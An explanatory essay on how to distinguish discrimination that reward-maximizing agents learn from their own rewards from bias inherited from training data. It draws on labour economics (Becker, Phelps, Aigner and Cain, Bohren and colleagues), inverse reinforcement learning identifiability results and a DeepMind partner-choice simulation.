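# Telling learned discrimination in reward-maximizing agents apart from inherited data bias

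## Where unequal treatment by an agent can come from

An agent here is a computer system that makes decisions in pursuit of a numerical score, or reward. It might choose whom a company interviews, which loan applications a bank approves or who sees an advertisement. Learned discrimination is unequal treatment of groups of people that an agent learns from the rewards its own decisions earn. Inherited data bias is unequal treatment that an agent copies from human-made data, such as old hiring decisions or internet text, that its developers used to train it before it began acting for reward.

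Learned discrimination and inherited data bias call for different repairs, but they are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same decisions. Economists have worked on a related problem since the 1950s. An employer who turns away members of a group may dislike the group, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or the employer may use group membership to predict something about each applicant that a test or interview does not show, which they call statistical discrimination. These categories describe why the decision-maker discriminates, whereas "learned" and "inherited" describe where the pattern of decisions came from, so the two distinctions only partly overlap.

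### One hiring agent, four explanations

Suppose a company uses an agent to hire customer-service workers. For each vacancy, the agent sees two finalists with the same test score, one from group A and one from group B, and hires one of them. Six months later, the company reviews the new worker's output and customer ratings, then gives the agent a reward of 1 for a good hire or 0 for a bad one. The agent has hired the applicant from group A for each of the last hundred vacancies.

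This record could have at least four explanations. One is inherited data bias, where the developers may have first trained the agent to imitate ten years of decisions by the company's recruiters, who preferred A, and the agent kept that preference.

The agent may instead have started with no bias toward either group and learned from its own hires that, among workers with the same score, A workers earn a good mark 70 percent of the time and B workers 60 percent. If those rates are correct and reflect the work itself, this is accurate statistical discrimination learned from reward.

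A third possibility is that the groups do equally well, but the agent's first few B hires happened to go badly. It stopped hiring from B, and no further evidence arrived to correct the impression. The agent then acts on a false belief formed from too few trials. ("Belief" here means only an estimate, which the system may store as a number or merely imply by its choices.)

Unequal treatment can also come from customers' tastes, which reach the agent through its reward. Suppose workers from groups A and B do the job equally well, but some customers dislike B and give its members lower ratings. The agent then correctly learns that hiring from B earns less reward.

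### How an agent learns from reward

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training on reward changes the policy so that actions that earned high reward become more likely. The hiring desk is a small bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them. Here the options are "hire from A" and "hire from B".

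A simple agent keeps one estimate for each option and corrects it after each hire:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / n

where n is the number of hires from that group so far. This is just a running average. If the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate, it can go wrong quickly. Let both groups truly succeed 60 percent of the time, and let the agent start with three hires from each. The chance that at most one of the three B hires succeeds is about 35 percent. In that case the estimate for B stands at one third or lower, while the estimate for A, which every new hire updates, drifts toward 60 percent. Unless A has a remarkably bad run, the agent never hires from B again.

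Underestimates persist because the agent stops hiring from the group and gets no new evidence, whereas overestimates lead to more hires, which correct them. The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option to learn about it rather than because it looks best now. An agent that tosses a coin in one vacancy out of ten would still hire about five B applicants per hundred vacancies and would gradually find its mistake. But exploration lowers reward when the groups really do differ. If 70 percent of A hires and 60 percent of B hires turn out well, each exploratory B hire means 0.1 fewer good hires on average. An agent that maximizes reward over a short horizon therefore has little reason to explore much. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects too little exploration with biases that language models form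 about invented groups.

What an agent learns from reward can be stored in either of two places. One is its neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents with reinforcement learning (training on reward), which changed the agents' policies by changing their weights. A policy learned this way persists until someone trains the network again.

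A language model can make the hiring choices without any such training. The company puts each past hire and its mark into the conversation as text, and the model takes that text into account when it makes the next choice, without changing its weights. In a fresh conversation, the model loses whatever it picked up from those marks unless someone feeds the record back in. A preference it copied from its training text would remain. So if a model that favors A stops doing so in a fresh conversation, it was probably responding to the marks, though they may also have brought out a tendency already present in its weights.

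One system can go through several stages. For example, developers train a language model on human text, then adjust its weights using a reward model (a model trained on human ratings to score another model's outputs). A company then lets the language model adapt to results within a conversation. A preference for A can enter at any stage.

### Discrimination by taste

The Chicago economist Gary Becker brought discrimination into economics with his 1957 book, *The Economics of Discrimination*. His encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* explains that people with a taste for discrimination will forfeit income to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group, and that the amount they would forfeit measures the strength of the taste. Becker expected readers to find this a cold account of hatred, but he argued that a hatred cannot be very strong if its holder will not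 give up resources to satisfy it.

Williams (2015), in the lecture notes *Discrimination*, writes the employer's version as a maximization problem. The employer chooses the numbers of workers N_A and N_B to maximize

pF(N_A + N_B) − w_A N_A − w_B N_B − d N_B

Here p is the price of the product, F is output, and w_A and w_B are the wages of the two groups. Output depends only on the total number of workers, so A and B workers are equally productive. The last term represents the employer's prejudice against B workers. An employer with d above zero acts as though each B worker cost w_B + d, and hires from B only if B's wage is lower than A's by at least d. If A workers earn $20 an hour and d is $3, the employer hires B workers only at $17 an hour or less.

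A prejudiced employer gives up profit, and an employer without the prejudice can hire the cheaper B workers and expand. Williams quotes Kenneth Arrow, another founder of the field, who concluded that under competition Becker's employer model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain". Later economists have rescued the model by adding job search costs, among other things. Even in the original model, employers' average prejudice does not set the wage gap, because if only a small share of employers are prejudiced, B workers can all find jobs with other employers at full pay.

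Becker considered a taste for discrimination among co-workers and customers as well as employers. According to *Customer Discrimination and Employment Outcomes for Minority Workers*, competition in his model wears away discrimination by employers and co-workers. Discrimination by customers can survive competition because customers who avoid a Black employee pay a higher price and so subsidize the discrimination themselves, as the Chicago economist Kevin Murphy explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015). An employer with no prejudice then earns more by discriminating. EconoFact, an economics site, also makes the point that profit-seeking businesses discriminate when consumers will pay for it, using the era of the Green Book, the guide that listed businesses willing to serve Black travellers.

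In his article, Becker expected more discrimination when a minimum wage or an equal-pay law keeps B's wage from falling, because employers then lose no money by refusing B workers. The hiring agent is in a similar situation when two finalists would earn it the same reward. Always choosing A doesn't lower its reward, so the reward doesn't discourage a preference for A that the agent copied from the recruiters, and that preference could survive a great deal of training.

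### Discrimination by belief

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) describes a traveller in a strange town who always dines outside the hotel without checking its restaurant. The traveller discriminates against the hotel and sometimes misses a better meal, but the rule is sensible if checking takes significant effort and the traveller believes the hotel's food is worse at least half the time. Employers can likewise discriminate against Black applicants or women without any distaste for them, by using race or sex as a stand-in for information they have not gathered.

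Phelps also asked where the employer's belief comes from. It might rest on the employer's own "previous statistical experience" with the groups, or on "prevailing sociological beliefs" about the disadvantages their members face growing up. This distinction, made decades earlier about people, is close to the one between discrimination an agent learns and bias it inherits from data. Phelps did not need to pursue it because his model works the same way in both cases.

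Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the model its standard form. An applicant has a true skill q that the employer cannot see and a test score y that equals q plus a random error u. If skill and error follow normal distributions, the best prediction of skill is

predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × y, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

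The number γ is the test's reliability. If the test is perfect, γ is 1 and the group average doesn't affect the prediction. The noisier the test, the more weight the employer gives the group average. For example, if group A averages 60, group B averages 50 and γ is 0.5, the employer predicts 65 for an A applicant who scores 70 and 60 for a B applicant with the same score. If γ is 0.9, the predictions are 69 and 68.

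An agent with accurate beliefs can favour one group even when both are equally able on average. Aigner and Cain thought it more realistic that a test should be less reliable for one group, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white ones. Suppose both groups average 60, and the test's reliability is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B. At a score of 80, the A applicant's predicted skill is 76 and the B applicant's is 68. At a score of 40, the order reverses, with 44 for A and 52 for B. An employer who pays everyone in proportion to their predicted skill will pay the two groups the same on average, but an employer who hires only from the top will favour A. If the cutoff is a predicted skill of 70, an A applicant needs a score of 72.5 and a B applicant needs 85.

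Economists disagree about whether to call this discrimination. Aigner and Cain held that paying people their expected productivity is not economic discrimination, even when two people with the same score receive different pay. They did count it as discrimination when equally able groups receive unequal average pay. Phelps used the word more broadly and wrote that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". The broader use suits the hiring agent better, since the question there is why it treats two people with the same score differently.

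In Arrow's version of statistical discrimination, the labour market itself can produce group differences, which Phelps's model treats as coming from outside it. If employers expect little of B workers and reward their training poorly, B workers have less reason to invest in training, and the expectation comes true. An agent that learned from rewards in such a market would form an accurate belief about a difference that earlier decisions had helped to produce.

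All of this work concentrated on employers whose beliefs are right on average. Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs could last, because a firm that overpays A workers relative to B workers loses out to firms that judge better. They considered error an even less plausible explanation than prejudice, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction from discriminating. But they allowed in a footnote that a mistake could survive if all current and potential employers made it. That seems less unlikely when many firms can license the same agent, or agents trained on much the same text.

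*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) treats false beliefs as a separate category and traces them to stereotyping and lack of information. For example, an employer may judge two groups correctly overall but not know that the B members who apply for a particular job are an unusually strong subset of their group. Citing theoretical work by Lepage, Bohren and colleagues add that even an employer who updates beliefs flawlessly can stay wrong, for the same reason as in the bandit trap: learning about a group requires hiring from it, which the employer expects to be a bad choice. In their review of papers from ten journals between 1990 and 2018, 61.9 percent distinguished taste from statistical motives, but only 6.7 percent built the possibility of inaccurate beliefs into their analysis.

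### Matching the categories to the agent

| Source of the lean toward A | Nearest category in economics | Reward lost if the agent treated A and B alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited data bias | Whatever moved the people behind the data: taste, accurate belief or false belief | None, unless the copied preference also happens to pay |
| Accurate statistical discrimination learned from reward | Statistical discrimination as in Phelps, Arrow, and Aigner and Cain | Some |
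| False belief from too few trials | Inaccurate statistical discrimination | None |
| Taste carried by the reward | Becker's customer discrimination, or co-worker discrimination if colleagues' ratings enter the reward | Some |

Inherited data bias is the hardest source to classify as taste or belief. A recruiter may have rejected a B applicant out of dislike for B or because they thought B workers less reliable, but the old files record only the rejection. An agent that imitates the files copies the combined result of taste and belief without separating them. If it keeps favouring A when hiring from B would earn more reward, an economist could fit Becker's discrimination coefficient, d, to its choices and get a positive number, even though the agent need not dislike anyone. It forfeits reward because training has not yet changed its policy, or because it hires from B too rarely to give training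 the data it needs.

Reward training affects an agent roughly as competition affects Becker's firms. It tends to remove a preference that lowers reward, provided the agent explores enough to discover the loss, and it tends to strengthen one that customers reward. This makes taste carried by the reward hard to classify, because the agent accurately believes that B hires earn a good mark less often. Its estimates would be the same 70 and 60 percent if the difference came from the quality of the work. To separate the two cases, someone has to examine how the company arrives at the mark, in particular how much of it comes from customers' ratings.

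An agent's preference can also be both inherited from data and learned from reward. Recruiters may have favoured group A because workers from group A stayed longer in the job, in which case an agent that copied their decisions also inherited an accurate belief. Once the agent starts to earn reward, its own results confirm that belief. Either the recruiters' old files or the rewards from the agent's own hires would be enough to produce the preference, so it would be a mistake to ask which is the real source.

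The sources can also combine, with a lack of exploration preserving a false belief that the agent copied from its data. An agent that starts with a low estimate for B will hire few or no B candidates, so it doesn't get the evidence that would correct its belief. Bohren and colleagues note that, among people, one evaluator's false beliefs can spread to others who learn by watching that evaluator's decisions, and an agent trained on past decisions learns in the same way.

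### Why the source matters

Cleaning the data, by removing or correcting the recruiters' old decisions before training, deals with the cause if the agent merely copied the recruiters. But if favouring A earns reward, the agent can learn the preference again from its own hires, even after training on cleaned data.

If the company removed customers' ratings from the reward, or corrected them for customers' dislike of B, an agent that had been passing on that dislike would no longer gain by doing so. The same change would do little to an agent that stopped hiring from B after three unlucky trials, because it would never hire anyone from B and receive the corrected reward.

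That agent needs exploration. After fifty more B hires, its estimate would fall between roughly 46 and 74 percent about nineteen times in twenty. That is far enough from one third to expose the original error, but perhaps still low enough to stop the agent from hiring from B again if exploration ended there. If customers dislike B, forced exploration would have the opposite effect, because each additional hire would bring in more biased ratings and reinforce the agent's low estimate. If A workers do perform better at the same score, exploration would only confirm the difference, and the company would have to decide whether it wants an agent to act on group membership even when doing so increases reward.

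## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the source

A company that wants to repair its hiring agent may have little evidence beyond the agent's decisions. If it collects thousands of them, with each applicant's group and test score, it can measure precisely how much the agent favours group A and still not know why. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind does not narrow them down.

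### One hiring bar, several explanations

Bohren and colleagues, whose paper the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published in 2025, show the problem in a model with one employer and two groups of workers, M and F. The employer cannot see a worker's productivity and has to go by a test score, s, which equals productivity plus a random error. Four numbers describe how the employer sees each group:

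- μ is the group's average productivity.
- τ measures how alike the group's members are (one divided by the variance of their productivity).
- η is the precision of the test (one divided by the variance of its error).
- u is the hiring threshold, the lowest expected productivity the employer will accept from that group.

The first three are beliefs, and they may be false. Dislike of a group enters through u. An employer who combines the beliefs with the score by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, arrives at

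expected productivity = (τμ + ηs) / (τ + η)

This is Aigner and Cain's prediction formula in other symbols, with η/(τ + η) as the test's reliability. The employer hires when expected productivity is at least u. Multiplying both sides by τ + η, subtracting τμ and dividing by η gives the lowest score that gets a worker hired:

s = ((τ + η)/η) u − (τ/η) μ

If τ = 0.5, η = 2, u = 6 and μ = 5 for group M, the group's hiring bar is 1.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25. If the employer requires 6.75 from group F, it rejects F applicants whose scores would have got an M applicant hired. Changing any one of the four values for F can produce that higher bar.

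| What differs for group F | u | μ | τ | η | Score needed on one test | Average score needed on two tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (same as group M) | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.25 | 6.125 |
| Higher threshold | 6.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.75 | 6.575 |
| Lower believed average | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.75 | 6.375 |
| Members believed more alike | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.75 | 6.375 |
| Test believed less precise | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.75 | 6.375 |

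The last two rows depend on this employer wanting better-than-average workers. If F workers are all much alike, or the test is poor, a high F score is more likely to be luck. Both effects reverse for an employer who would accept an average applicant without any test.

Mixtures of preferences and beliefs can also explain the same decisions. With τ held at 0.5 and η at 2, every pair that satisfies u = 5.4 + 0.2μ gives a bar of 6.75. The pair u = 5.8 and μ = 2, for example, describes an employer who is more lenient toward F applicants but has such a low opinion of them that they still face the higher bar. Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for a set of preferences and beliefs that yields the same decisions.

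Even a researcher who knows how productive the groups really are can't tell from an employer's behaviour alone how prejudiced the employer is, which is a problem for outcome tests. Suppose F's true average is 4.5. A researcher who assumes the employer knows this will calculate u = 6.3 and report a modest prejudice. But if the employer believes the average is 3, there is no prejudice, and if the employer believes it is 5, the prejudice is larger than reported.

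Changing what the employer sees reveals more about the source. The table's last column applies the same formula with η doubled, since two tests are twice as precise as one. The gap between M and F shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45 if the employer has a higher threshold for F, but to 0.25 if any of the beliefs is responsible. More evidence about the individual reduces the influence of beliefs about the group but does not change a dislike of the group. Bohren and colleagues prove that the bars under two different amounts of information are enough to calculate u. The bars are not enough to identify which belief is responsible, as the three identical entries suggest, or whether it is true. The extra information must also be of the same kind, because an employer might trust school grades more for one group and test scores more for the other.

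The calculation depends on the employer using Bayes' rule to update on the second score. An agent that copied fixed cutoffs from recruiters might not do this. If it kept its cutoffs at 6.25 and 6.75 however many tests applicants took, the calculation would return thresholds of 6.25 and 6.75, and we would mistake the copied rule for a strong taste for discrimination.

Deb and Renou (2021) instead compare employers who read the same applications. If two employers hold the same beliefs about every applicant and differ only in how demanding they are, the less demanding one should invite everybody the other invites. In their example, one employer invites a certain man and rejects a certain woman, while the other does the reverse. At least one of them must therefore be using different thresholds for men and women, and a researcher can conclude this without productivity data. But the conclusion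 depends on the employers sharing the same beliefs. Deb and Renou show that if each employer has private information, with no limits on what it might be, any pattern of choices can be explained without discrimination. This would apply to two hiring agents that learned from different past hires.

### A taste that was mostly a false belief

To test how much the problem matters in practice, Bohren and colleagues ran a hiring experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In it, 589 people answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions, and another 577 acted as employers. Each employer viewed 20 of these workers' profiles and stated the highest wage, up to 50 cents, they would pay each worker. The profiles gave age, gender, country (the United States or India) and details such as a favourite film, but not the maths score. An employer who hired a worker earned one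 cent for each question the worker had answered correctly, minus the wage. The wage was drawn at random, and the hire went through only if the employer's stated maximum was at least that high, so employers had no reason to misstate the most they would pay.

The experimenters knew the workers' real scores, and after the first round of offers they asked employers what they thought each group had scored.

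| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in true scores (questions) | Gap employers believed in (questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India minus United States | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Age 33 and under minus over 33 | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 |

Employers offered workers in India 32.85 cents on average and workers in the United States 30.71. They believed the Indian workers had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, which is more than enough to explain the extra pay. This believed gap exceeds the pay gap by 0.58, which suggests, if anything, a slight preference for Americans. The American workers had actually scored slightly higher, though the difference was well within chance, so anyone who assumed that employers knew the scores would have to conclude that they disliked Americans.

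If employers' beliefs about gender were accurate, they would seem to be prejudiced against men by 2.27 cents, because men scored 3.32 points higher but were offered only 1.05 cents more. Using employers' actual beliefs reduces that figure to 0.84 cents. Even this remainder is weak evidence of a dislike of men, since employers who think it fair to pay people alike would also produce it. Caution about overpaying could also have shrunk the wage gaps, but probably not by itself, since employers' offers reflected 79 percent of the gap they believed in for country, 56 percent for gender and 29 percent for age.

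Employers might have made up beliefs afterwards to justify their offers. To test this, Bohren and colleagues promised a random half of the employers up to $5 for an accurate answer. The two halves gave nearly the same answers.

The experimenters then told employers the true group averages and asked for offers on ten more profiles. If a belief is only a cover for dislike, correct information should change little. The extra pay for Indian workers fell by half, or 1.07 cents. Comparing each employer's offers before and after the information, and adjusting for workers' age and gender, gives a drop of 1.65 cents out of 2.02. So most of the apparent taste was a mistake about the facts. The size of the remainder depends on the method, and the experimenters did not ask about beliefs again to check whether employers had fully accepted the figures.

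The same information widened the pay gap against women by 0.64 to 1.01 cents, depending on the method, because employers had underestimated how much better men did on this test. The smaller estimate is only weakly significant. Correcting a false belief moves decisions toward accurate statistical discrimination, which can mean more unequal treatment.

The stakes were small, the employers judged written profiles, and they knew that researchers were watching. These conditions may have made them less likely to act on dislike, so the experiment doesn't show how common each motive is among real employers. It does show that researchers who rely on a standard assumption can infer the wrong motive, and even identify the wrong group as the victim of prejudice.

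### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent may be pursuing from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how econometrics and machine learning independently developed much the same mathematics for it. Both fields usually assume that the agent maximizes its expected reward, perhaps with some randomness in its choices.

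Even if an analyst assumes that an agent maximizes some reward, many rewards can explain its behaviour. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. An agent that always hires from A could be maximizing a reward that is the same for every hire. Now suppose the agent hires from A 90 percent of the time, and the analyst assumes that it picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a common model of noisy choice. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would predict equal hiring from A and B, but a reward of log 0.9 for A and log 0.1 for B fits perfectly. That reward only restates the hiring rates, so it would fit them whatever their cause.

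When decisions have later consequences, even perfect knowledge of an optimal policy does not separate immediate rewards from future ones, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A penalty on the day the agent hires a B worker and a suitably larger penalty six months later can lead to the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if the analyst knows how the environment works and how the agent discounts the future, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour differ only through a value attached to each situation the agent can be in. It traces this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

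That ambiguity is fairly mild for detecting discrimination. In a one-off choice between two finalists, the extra value cancels, so the analyst can recover how much more reward the agent expects from A than from B. But this difference is again a single number that could reflect a dislike of B or a low opinion of B's work. Knowing "how the environment works" means knowing how B hires turn out, and the analyst has to assume that the agent knows this too.

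Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent pursues its goals well. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors, so a false belief about group B is part of the planner. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is almost trivial, because one can define a planner that produces the policy no matter what the reward is.

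Their construction gives three extreme readings of an agent that always hires from A. The agent may have no reward and follow a fixed rule to hire from A. It may earn reward for each A hire and maximize it. Or it may earn reward for each B hire and minimize it. The last reading is implausible, but it predicts every decision as well as the others do. The first two matter more here because the fixed rule resembles an inherited habit and the reward for hiring from A resembles a taste for A.

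Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the source of an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By that measure, the extreme readings are among the simplest, because each adds very little to a description of the policy itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity does not even distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is complicated, because it has to say exactly where and how the agent goes wrong.

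Watching the agent in more settings removes some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh show how an experimenter can choose the environments that reveal the most about the reward, much as a second test score helped to separate threshold from belief. But they assume that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the analyst doesn't know how rational the agent is, any number of environments may be too few. People often agree to some extent about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Such assumptions are at least familiar when the employer is human, but it is much less clear which ones suit a neural network.

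### Reading the reward instead

The source of discrimination seems much easier to check in an agent than in a human employer. The company can read the code that computes its agent's reward, while nobody can look up an employer's distaste for a group.

The source is much easier to identify when the reward is a short written formula. Suppose it gives 1 for a good hire and 0 for a bad one, based only on the quality of the work. The reward then gives the agent no reason to set a different u for each group. If the agent maximizes this reward and still demands 6.75 from one group and 6.25 from the other, the cause must be its beliefs. Rawat and Rust argue that, in general, an analyst who knows the reward can infer beliefs from choices. The company could then compare the implied belief, such as an average of 3, with how that group's workers have actually performed.

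The reward formula has to be examined together with its inputs, because customer ratings can reflect a dislike of group B and so bias the reward even when the formula doesn't include group membership.

A reward is harder to inspect when it comes from a reward model, because a neural network has no line of code that refers to group B. Its owners can compare its scores on pairs of answers that differ only in the group mentioned. That would reveal a difference in the cases they try, but not its cause. The human raters may have marked down answers favourable to B because they disliked B or because they believed something about B, so the original question now applies to the raters' judgements.

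Outsiders usually cannot run the reward model, so they have to reconstruct it from the language model's behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that such reconstructions share the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, because infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour. It proposes a method that uses failures in the reconstruction, and reports that this narrows the range of rewards that fit.

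The most serious difficulty is that a policy does not necessarily optimize the reward it was trained on. Training may stop early, explore too little, or never include a case in which the inherited preference lowers the reward. A prompted language model is even further from an ideal reward maximizer, because its reward is described in its instructions and may never have shaped its weights.

Suppose an agent copied the recruiters' preference for A and kept it. The company finds nothing about groups in the reward, assumes that the agent maximizes that reward, and concludes that the agent must have a low estimate of B workers. But the network may contain no such estimate. An engineer who assumes perfect optimization can mistake an inherited habit for a false belief, just as the economists who assumed accurate beliefs mistook false beliefs for tastes.

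Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the standard models of choice can be about the link between reward and behaviour before the conclusions fail. They expect every such model to be somewhat wrong in practice, and they cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced these errors. Developers have more to work with than an economist studying employers, since they know the training procedure and can run the agent again under other conditions. They therefore have reason to experiment on the agent instead of relying on reading its reward.

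### What "taste" can mean for an agent

Becker uses "taste" to describe someone who dislikes a group and will pay to avoid it. The word can still apply to an agent in two ways that don't assume the agent feels anything.

The source of discrimination can be a term in the reward. Bohren and colleagues derive the hiring threshold u from what a hire is worth to the employer. In a simple version, hiring a worker of productivity a is worth a + b and not hiring is worth 6, so the employer hires when expected productivity is at least 6 − b. If customers' dislike reduces the reward by 0.4 for every F hire, b is −0.4 and the agent's threshold for F is 6.4, the same as for the prejudiced employer in the table. An agent using this threshold has no false belief and gives up no reward.

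"Taste" can also refer to an inherited habit in the policy that lowers reward. For example, an agent may keep choosing A applicants because the recruiters did, even though B hires would turn out well more often. If the two groups did equally well, the same habit would not lower reward, so Becker's definition would not count it as a taste, even though B applicants would be no better off.

The lost reward alone doesn't prove a leftover preference, because an agent with a false belief about B can lose just as much. Correcting the agent's estimate removes the false belief but not a leftover preference. Applying that distinction requires an agent whose estimates are separate from its choices, such as the simple bandit agent that keeps a running average for each group. If such an agent wrongly avoids B, the error is in a stored number, and it makes sense to call it a belief. A network trained to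 imitate recruiters may store only a tendency to choose A. Whether that tendency is more like a belief or a taste depends on how it changes with evidence, which can be tested in part by eliciting the agent's estimates and correcting them.

Becker's measure, the amount a person will pay to avoid a group, also behaves differently in the two cases. Suppose the company adds a bonus to the reward for every B hire. An agent that maximizes a reward with a 0.4 penalty for B will choose B over an otherwise equal finalist once the bonus exceeds 0.4. A network with an inherited bias, whose weights no longer change and which gets no information about the bonus, will not switch however large the bonus is. If training resumes with enough exploration, a tiny bonus may remove the same network's preference, and no bonus may be needed if B workers already do better. When the preference is inherited, the reward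 an agent gives up therefore reflects its lack of further training more than the strength of its preference.

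## Experiments in which group membership predicts reward

In a simulation, the experimenter decides whether group membership predicts reward and can train the agent without any human data. If such an agent treats groups unequally, it can't have copied this from people. Researchers at DeepMind published an early experiment of this kind in 2021. Later experiments used language models, which had already been trained on a lot of human text, so the experimenters had to show that the reward added to any bias the models had inherited from that text.

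### A boat race with two colours of rower

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a game about choosing partners. Six players stand on a river bank and earn reward by collecting apples, most of which are on the far side. Each boat needs two rowers, and each rower can paddle or flail. Paddling is fast if the partner paddles too. Flailing is slow whatever the partner does, and it can reduce a paddling partner's reward by half a point. An episode lasts two or eight races, and players can change partners before each race.

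Every player is either purple or teal and wears a badge, a pattern of four dark or light pixels that identifies the player for one episode only. A player can therefore pick a partner by colour, which is easy to see, or by tracking how the wearer of each badge has rowed.

Before training any agents, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues calculated how much different ways of choosing would earn in a simplified game. Two cooperating partners earn R each per round, and a player who cooperates with a defector earns S. The chance that the first partner cooperates is ρ, and the game lasts k rounds. The last two columns use R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5.

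| Strategy | Total payoff | k = 2 | k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose by colour and cooperate whatever the partner does | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 3 | 12 |
| Choose by colour but leave any partner who defects | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^k)(R − S) | 3.75 | 21.01 |
| Choose by colour once, watch everyone, then choose only cooperators | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Know the cooperators from the start | kR | 6 | 24 |

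In the second formula, a player who leaves defectors loses R − S for each one it meets, and the terms in front of R − S give the number it should expect to meet. When ρ is 0.5, that number is 0.75 over two rounds and just under 1 over eight rounds.

Leaving defectors adds only 0.75 points in the short game but 9 in the long one, so agents in longer games have more reason to judge partners as individuals. They have less reason when colour predicts cooperation well. If nine in ten purple players cooperate, an agent that goes by colour alone earns 5.4 points in two rounds, and one that watches everybody earns 5.7. The first agent loses only 0.3 points by relying on the group, like the traveller in Phelps's example who never checks the hotel restaurant.

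To populate the game, the researchers trained each bot with a bonus for either always paddling or always flailing, then froze its weights. Each training community had 10 purple bots and 10 teal bots, and half of the 20 paddled. The researchers made 11 communities by varying n, the number of purple paddlers, from 0 to 10. When n is 5, colour doesn't predict whether a bot paddles. When n is 10, every purple bot paddles and every teal bot flails, and when n is 0 the pattern reverses.

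A new learner then played with five bots drawn at random from its community in each episode. The researchers used two learning algorithms, each with and without an LSTM, a network component that serves as memory. They trained one purple and one teal learner for every combination of community, episode length and design, 176 agents in all.

For the test, each agent played 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour had nothing to do with how they rowed. The researchers counted the agent's partners and computed a discrimination index:

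D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

P_pc is the number of times the agent shared a boat with a purple cooperator, P_td the number of times with a teal defector, and so on. An agent that rows with 20 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors, 5 teal cooperators and 5 teal defectors has an index of 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. An agent that rows with 20 cooperators and 5 defectors of each colour has an index of −30. In simulations, choosing partners at random nearly always gave an index between −10 and 10, and choosing by colour alone gave an index between 28 and 48.

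| Agent | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Agents trained on eight races discriminated less than those trained on two, as expected from the payoffs. Only agents with memory discriminated less by the end of an episode than at its start. These averages cover large differences between communities. In the last race, agents from unbiased communities had an index slightly below zero, while agents from heavily biased ones all had a positive index, often close to that of an agent that looks only at colour.

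Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expected the agents with memory to find paddlers reliably by the eighth race, but even these agents did not. They concluded that all their agents behaved most like the first strategy in the payoff table. In the simplified eight-round game, that strategy earns little more than half as much as watching everyone.

### Why the response was gradual and why it lasted

The index rose roughly linearly with the bias of the training community. A perfect reward maximizer that can see only colour should always choose the colour that paddles more often, however small the difference, so its index should jump as soon as n moves away from 5.

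Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, because five bots drawn from twenty may not reflect the pattern in the whole community. When n is 6, a random purple bot is a better partner than a random teal one 36 percent of the time, a worse one 16 percent of the time and an equally good one 48 percent of the time. When n is 9, those figures are 81, 1 and 18 percent.

This can't be the whole explanation, since choosing purple still earns more on average at n = 6. Another likely factor is that a small average advantage gives training a weak, noisy signal, which may never push the policy all the way to "always purple". Either way, these agents responded to a modest reduction in the community's bias, whereas the theory predicts that such a reduction would change nothing.

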